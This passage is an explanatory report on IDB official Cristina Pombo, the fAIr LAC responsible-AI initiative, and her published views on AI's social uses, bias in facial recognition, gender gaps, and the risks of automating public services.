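In the framework, Vargas and colleagues found a lack of rigorous evidence on what AI achieves, especially outside the leading countries, and made AI's effects on jobs, inequality and public services a research priority. They also concluded that the region had yet to turn high-level principles into clear policies, the problem fAIr LAC had set out to solve five years earlier.

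IDB Lab, meanwhile, has concentrated on business. Its RAI 4 Growth project, prepared in 2024, has a budget of $3.2 million, six times fAIr LAC's first funding. The Spanish digital industry association Adigital runs most of it. Over three years, the project is to provide training, tools and certification to start-ups, smaller companies and investors, initially in Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico and Uruguay. Carrasco and colleagues argue that responsible AI makes companies more competitive. This may be true for companies that want to sell in Europe, where the rules are strict, but it fits poorly with the framework's finding that developers in the region often have to choose between ethics and profit. Planned checks after six and twelve months on how participants apply their training could provide better evidence.

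In 2025 IDB Lab sought consultants to revise the self-assessment tool, according to IDB's *Actualización y mejora conceptual de la herramienta de autodiagnóstico "fAIr LAC 3S"*. The project was still producing documents in 2026.

It is unclear who runs fAIr LAC+ now. The best clue is a $650,000 project to help countries develop AI, which the bank approved on July 21, 2025, and classifies as e-government, according to IDB's *Supporting the Advancement of AI in Latin America and the Caribbean*. The project document, *Apoyo al Avance de la IA en América Latina y el Caribe*, names Miguel Porrúa as leader and Muente as his alternate. Pombo is not on the eight-person team. The project's title does not mention fAIr LAC, so the project does not prove that Porrúa took over the initiative, but it suggests that the center of the bank's AI work has moved away from the Social Sector.

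## Pombo's public views on the benefits and risks of AI

Pombo consistently supports the use of AI in social services, and her main worry is that it will make inequality worse. Her opinions appear in an article, several blog posts, a keynote abstract and an interview, dating from 2018 to 2023. Most are short pieces for general readers. She wrote fAIr LAC's founding document with three colleagues, so it is a poor guide to her own views.

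### Social benefits and the risk of inequality

Pombo's article *The IDB is bringing responsible and ethical AI to Latin America* appeared on the OECD's AI policy site on June 3, 2020, according to her profile there. She began with a 2017 estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030, raising global GDP by 14%. China's GDP could rise by up to 26% and North America's by 14.5%. She wrote that Latin America would capture only 5.4% of the $15.7 trillion and fall further behind.

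That last figure is almost certainly a misreading. In PwC's report, 5.4% is the expected rise in Latin America's own GDP, just as 26% is the expected rise in China's. Cabrol and colleagues made the same mistake in the 2020 technical note, which Pombo co-wrote. The region does badly on either reading, but the correct one can be compared with a newer estimate. Chaparro Rincón (2026) reported in November, in *La adopción plena de la inteligencia artificial puede elevar un 5,1 %*, that the IDB now thinks efficient adoption of AI could raise the region's GDP by 5.1% over ten years. That is close to the rise PwC had expected by 2030, but it would come later.

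Pombo was more interested in social problems. She wrote that 64 million people in Latin America had been diagnosed with diabetes and that 35% of them, about 22 million, had never seen an ophthalmologist. Diabetes can damage the retina before a patient notices anything. Software can check a photograph of the eye for this damage, so a clinic without a specialist could find out which patients need to see one. Her other example was the more than 22% of students aged 18 to 24 who had left school before finishing high school. She did not explain what AI would do in either case. Even if it identified the people who needed help, the patients would still need treatment, and the students might need money.

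She also warned that AI seemed in some ways "on track to widen the inequality gap". Her answer was fAIr LAC, which offers self-assessments, guidance on rules and pilots for vulnerable groups. These could make individual systems fairer but would do much less to narrow the gap with China and North America, which depends largely on investment and skills.

### Bias before the data

Seven weeks later, Pombo wrote about racial bias in facial recognition. The Portuguese version is dated July 24, 2020, on her author page, *Cristina Pombo*. The Spanish version, IDB's *Tres puntos sobre sesgos en la tecnología*, starts with a Google advertisement in which a Black woman in a dark room unlocks a Pixel 4 phone with her face. Google seemed to have solved a known problem just as Amazon, IBM and Microsoft were restricting or stopping sales of facial recognition.

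Pombo argued that the software fails on Black women's faces because the engineers who built it left them out of the training data. The engineers did not think to include Black women, she said, because they live in a world with few of them.

Pombo was also uneasy that companies would have to fill this gap by scanning the faces of people from the groups they had neglected, an idea she found half dystopian. She did not oppose it, but wanted companies to be clear about what they collect, how, with what consent and at what price, much as researchers are when they run scientific surveys. She thought the history of medical experiments on minorities gave people good reason to be suspicious.

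#### The Gender Shades study

Pombo cited no study in the post, but the 2020 technical note uses the best-known one, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). *Gender Shades* tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong for at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

A single accuracy figure can hide a difference that large. Suppose 5 of every 100 test photographs show darker-skinned women and the rest lighter-skinned men. At the error rates above, the program would be right about 97.5% of the time, and a buyer who saw only that number would think it worked well.

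The study supports Pombo's concern better than it supports her explanation. It tested software that guesses gender, whereas unlocking a phone requires deciding whether two images show the same person. Buolamwini and Gebru also tested finished products from the outside, so they could not check which faces the companies had used for training.

The programs came from IBM, Microsoft and Face++, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. In a follow-up audit, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini found similar disparities in Amazon's software, though the three original companies had by then sharply cut their error rates for darker-skinned women. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of 189 face-matching algorithms. Many wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often for Black or Asian faces than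 for white ones. Some algorithms from Asian developers did not have this gap for Asian faces, which fits Pombo's view that it matters whose faces the developers had in mind.

These results are old, and the products have changed since. Ekos' *PNUD advierte que la IA con sesgos reales es uno de los* reports a warning from the UN Development Programme that facial recognition has spread fast in Latin America and that its errors affect women most, especially racialized women. The report gives no error rates to compare with the earlier tests.

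#### Fairness or power

Pombo wrote that two weeks earlier she would have ended the post by calling for ethical use of the technology. Then Pratyusha Kalluri, an AI researcher at Stanford, published a column in *Nature* urging people to stop asking whether AI is good or fair and "ask how it shifts power". Kalluri wanted the people AI is most likely to harm, such as Indigenous peoples and people on low incomes, to help design it. Pombo invited readers to send ideas for applying this in the region. Kalluri's argument is the most radical in any of Pombo's pieces, but Pombo did not say how far she agreed with it.

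She returned to bias in her 2021 keynote at the Big Data Forum in Trinidad and Tobago. In the abstract, she wrote that to fight inequality with technology "first we need to eliminate bias and incorporate ethics", and that bias exists even before anyone collects data. She may have meant only that projects should check for bias first, since fAIr LAC was supporting pilots at the time, but the abstract is too short to settle this. Taken literally, the need to eliminate bias first would stop every project, because a system that is free of bias under one reasonable definition of fairness may be biased under another, as in the scholarship example.

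### Women and technology

One remedy, if bias starts with a system's builders, is to change who builds it. Pombo had already argued for this in October 2018, in a post for the International Day of the Girl. She cited a Microsoft study of 11,500 girls in Europe, in which 41% of those with female role models in science and technology were interested in these subjects, compared with 26% of those without.

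She called this almost double, and by the end of the post double, but it is about 1.6 times as many. The figure also doesn't show that role models create the interest, since a girl who already likes science is more likely to know of women who work in it. She also cited an IDB study that found no difference in mathematics results between boys and girls whose mothers had a university education. Such families also tend to have more money, so the mothers' education may not explain the result.

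Pombo discussed AI more directly in another post on an IDB blog, in whose title she asked whether the glass ceiling is also digital. The post is undated but probably also from 2018, since she cited 2017 data and called the bank's 2018 monograph recent. She quoted a World Economic Forum estimate that women would need 217 more years to reach economic parity with men. She wrote that AI could worsen this inequality by learning from unequal careers, as in the LinkedIn case from the monograph. She argued that people have to supervise algorithms because an algorithm cannot consciously correct a prejudice it has learned, and that this supervision would matter more as AI spread into hiring and promotion.

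She also wanted more women online. In poor areas of ten cities, including Bogotá and Nairobi, women were 50% less likely than men to be connected to the internet. Citing research she did not name, she wrote that if women became frequent users of digital technology twice as fast, workplace equality could arrive by 2040 in developed countries and by 2060 in developing ones, well over a century sooner. That is a lot to expect from digital skills, since she also wrote that cultural bias holds women back.

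### What to check before automating a service

Pombo, Ravi Gupta and Mirjana Stankovic turned the advice in their 2018 monograph into an IDB blog post, *Servicio social con inteligencia artificial*. The post reduces the monograph's five conditions for automating a service to four: knowing the difference between predicting a problem and understanding its cause, having enough good data, checking that the data represent the population, and protecting the tool from hackers.

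To show the difference between prediction and causation, they described a Stanford laboratory that uses images to predict which areas are poor. One sign is a lack of light at night. Darkness does not cause poverty, but it can help a government decide where to send aid. The government would need other evidence to determine what kind of aid works.

Their example of why a tool needs enough data is weaker. They wrote that a developer must train a crime-prediction tool on enough examples of criminal and non-criminal activity. But police records cover only the crimes that people reported or the police found, so a heavily patrolled neighborhood can look more dangerous than it is, and adding more records of the same kind won't correct this. They raised a related concern when they discussed whether data represent the population, and warned against predicting that someone will reoffend from race alone.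 They also favored open-source software, arguing that a tool can be secure without being closed.

Pombo later wrote a broader post on AI's risks for an IDB blog, which she signed alone as coordinator of fAIr LAC. She cited a 2022 report, so it dates from that year or later. Her list has five risks:

- leaks of personal data
- extreme surveillance, and manipulation by the companies or governments that hold the data
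- echo chambers, where people see only ideas they already share, which she thought especially dangerous for policymakers
- models that underrepresent some groups, above all in health and education
- having information but no plan of action

The last is easy to overlook, and it applies to her own examples from 2020. A list of students likely to drop out, for instance, is of little use to a school that can't help them.

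She believed people could anticipate and reduce such risks by setting clear protocols for each stage of a system's life. To help them, fAIr LAC offered self-assessments for public agencies and start-ups, manuals for project leaders and technical teams, and a guide to auditing algorithms. All five tools are for people who build, commission or check systems, not for the people those systems affect, whom Kalluri had wanted to involve. One reader commented that citizens should have a greater role in oversight.

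Self-assessment is also a weak defense against surveillance, because a government that wants to spy on its citizens has little reason to answer a questionnaire honestly. Pombo had been firmer on surveillance in *La importancia de conocer e implementar las buenas prácticas*, an IDB post written with Cynthia Martínez, a colleague in the Social Sector. They warned that without regulation, digital surveillance and mass collection of personal data could restrict fundamental rights. They also warned of opacity, when people cannot tell what a system collects about them or who receives it.

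### The 2023 interview in Peru

Pombo discussed AI more generally in April 2023, when Gadgerss (2023) interviewed her at the Data & AI Summit in Peru. Asked whether an AI era was beginning, she said it was possible but that she was cautious about claiming so. She said AI was changing how people live and work, but that there were still doubts about accuracy, reliability, privacy and bias. She thought AI's impact would probably be transformative and compared its potential to that of the industrial revolution, but stressed that nobody could predict the impact with certainty.

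Pombo preferred to speak of jobs that AI would affect rather than replace. If things went well, she said, lawyers would be replaced by other lawyers who used AI, not by AI itself. Even then, a firm whose lawyers work faster may need fewer of them. Later in the interview, however, she listed job replacement among the risks.

Pombo said AI was already making a significant difference in health and education. In health, it was helping doctors find disease earlier in CT and MRI scans, and researchers were using it to look for new drugs. In education, it could adapt lessons to each student and help produce videos and interactive materials. She gave no figures or studies for these benefits. She also mentioned predicting and preventing crime as a use of AI, but did not warn about biased data there, as she did for hospitals and schools.

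That warning was the first of five risks she described for health and education. A system that learns from records of discrimination against ethnic minority patients can repeat and amplify it, and one that grades students could do the same. The second risk was misuse of patients' and students' data. The third was that doctors might be unable to see how a system had reached a diagnosis. The other two were the loss of jobs and students coming to depend on the technology instead of learning to think critically.

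Pombo blamed Latin America's slow progress in AI on low research spending, a shortage of trained specialists, unclear rules and inequality. She thought Peru was well placed because it was one of eight countries in the region working on a regulatory framework, but said it needed to attend to training and talent.

At the end she called AI "un espejo", a mirror that would reflect the best and the worst of people. She warned that unless people were very careful, it could harm the least advantaged, enrich the powerful and widen the gap between them. The comparison fits a hiring tool that learns from biased decisions better than it fits plain errors, such as a fact invented by a chatbot, which need not reflect anyone's prejudice.

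### Advanced AI

Pombo has written very little about catastrophic risk. In the June 2020 article, she cited a Stanford University study to argue against predictions of AI as "an imminent threat to humankind", and added that useful applications were likely to emerge by 2030. She did not give the study's title, but her wording closely follows *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a 2016 report by a panel that Stanford hosted. The claim concerns only the near future, and she moved on to social services without discussing what might happen later.

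The 2020 technical note has more on the subject, though it expresses the shared view of four authors. Cabrol and colleagues distinguished narrow AI, which does one task, from general AI, which would apply what it learns to different tasks with creativity and a consciousness of its own. Superintelligence would surpass people in every kind of thinking. They wrote that all AI so far was narrow and that most experts thought general AI was many years away or would never arrive, but they cited no survey of experts. Their definition of general AI is also demanding, because a system might do most human work without being conscious.

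AI is no longer limited to single tasks, so the note's description of it is out of date. A general-purpose model like the ones behind ChatGPT can now write, translate, program and solve mathematical problems.

It is unclear what Pombo thinks of this progress. Neither her later post on risks nor the 2023 interview mentions human extinction or loss of control over AI, but both were about social services. The interview seems to be her last dated public statement on AI. The IDB's (2025) AI framework had many contributors, so it is not evidence of her own opinion.
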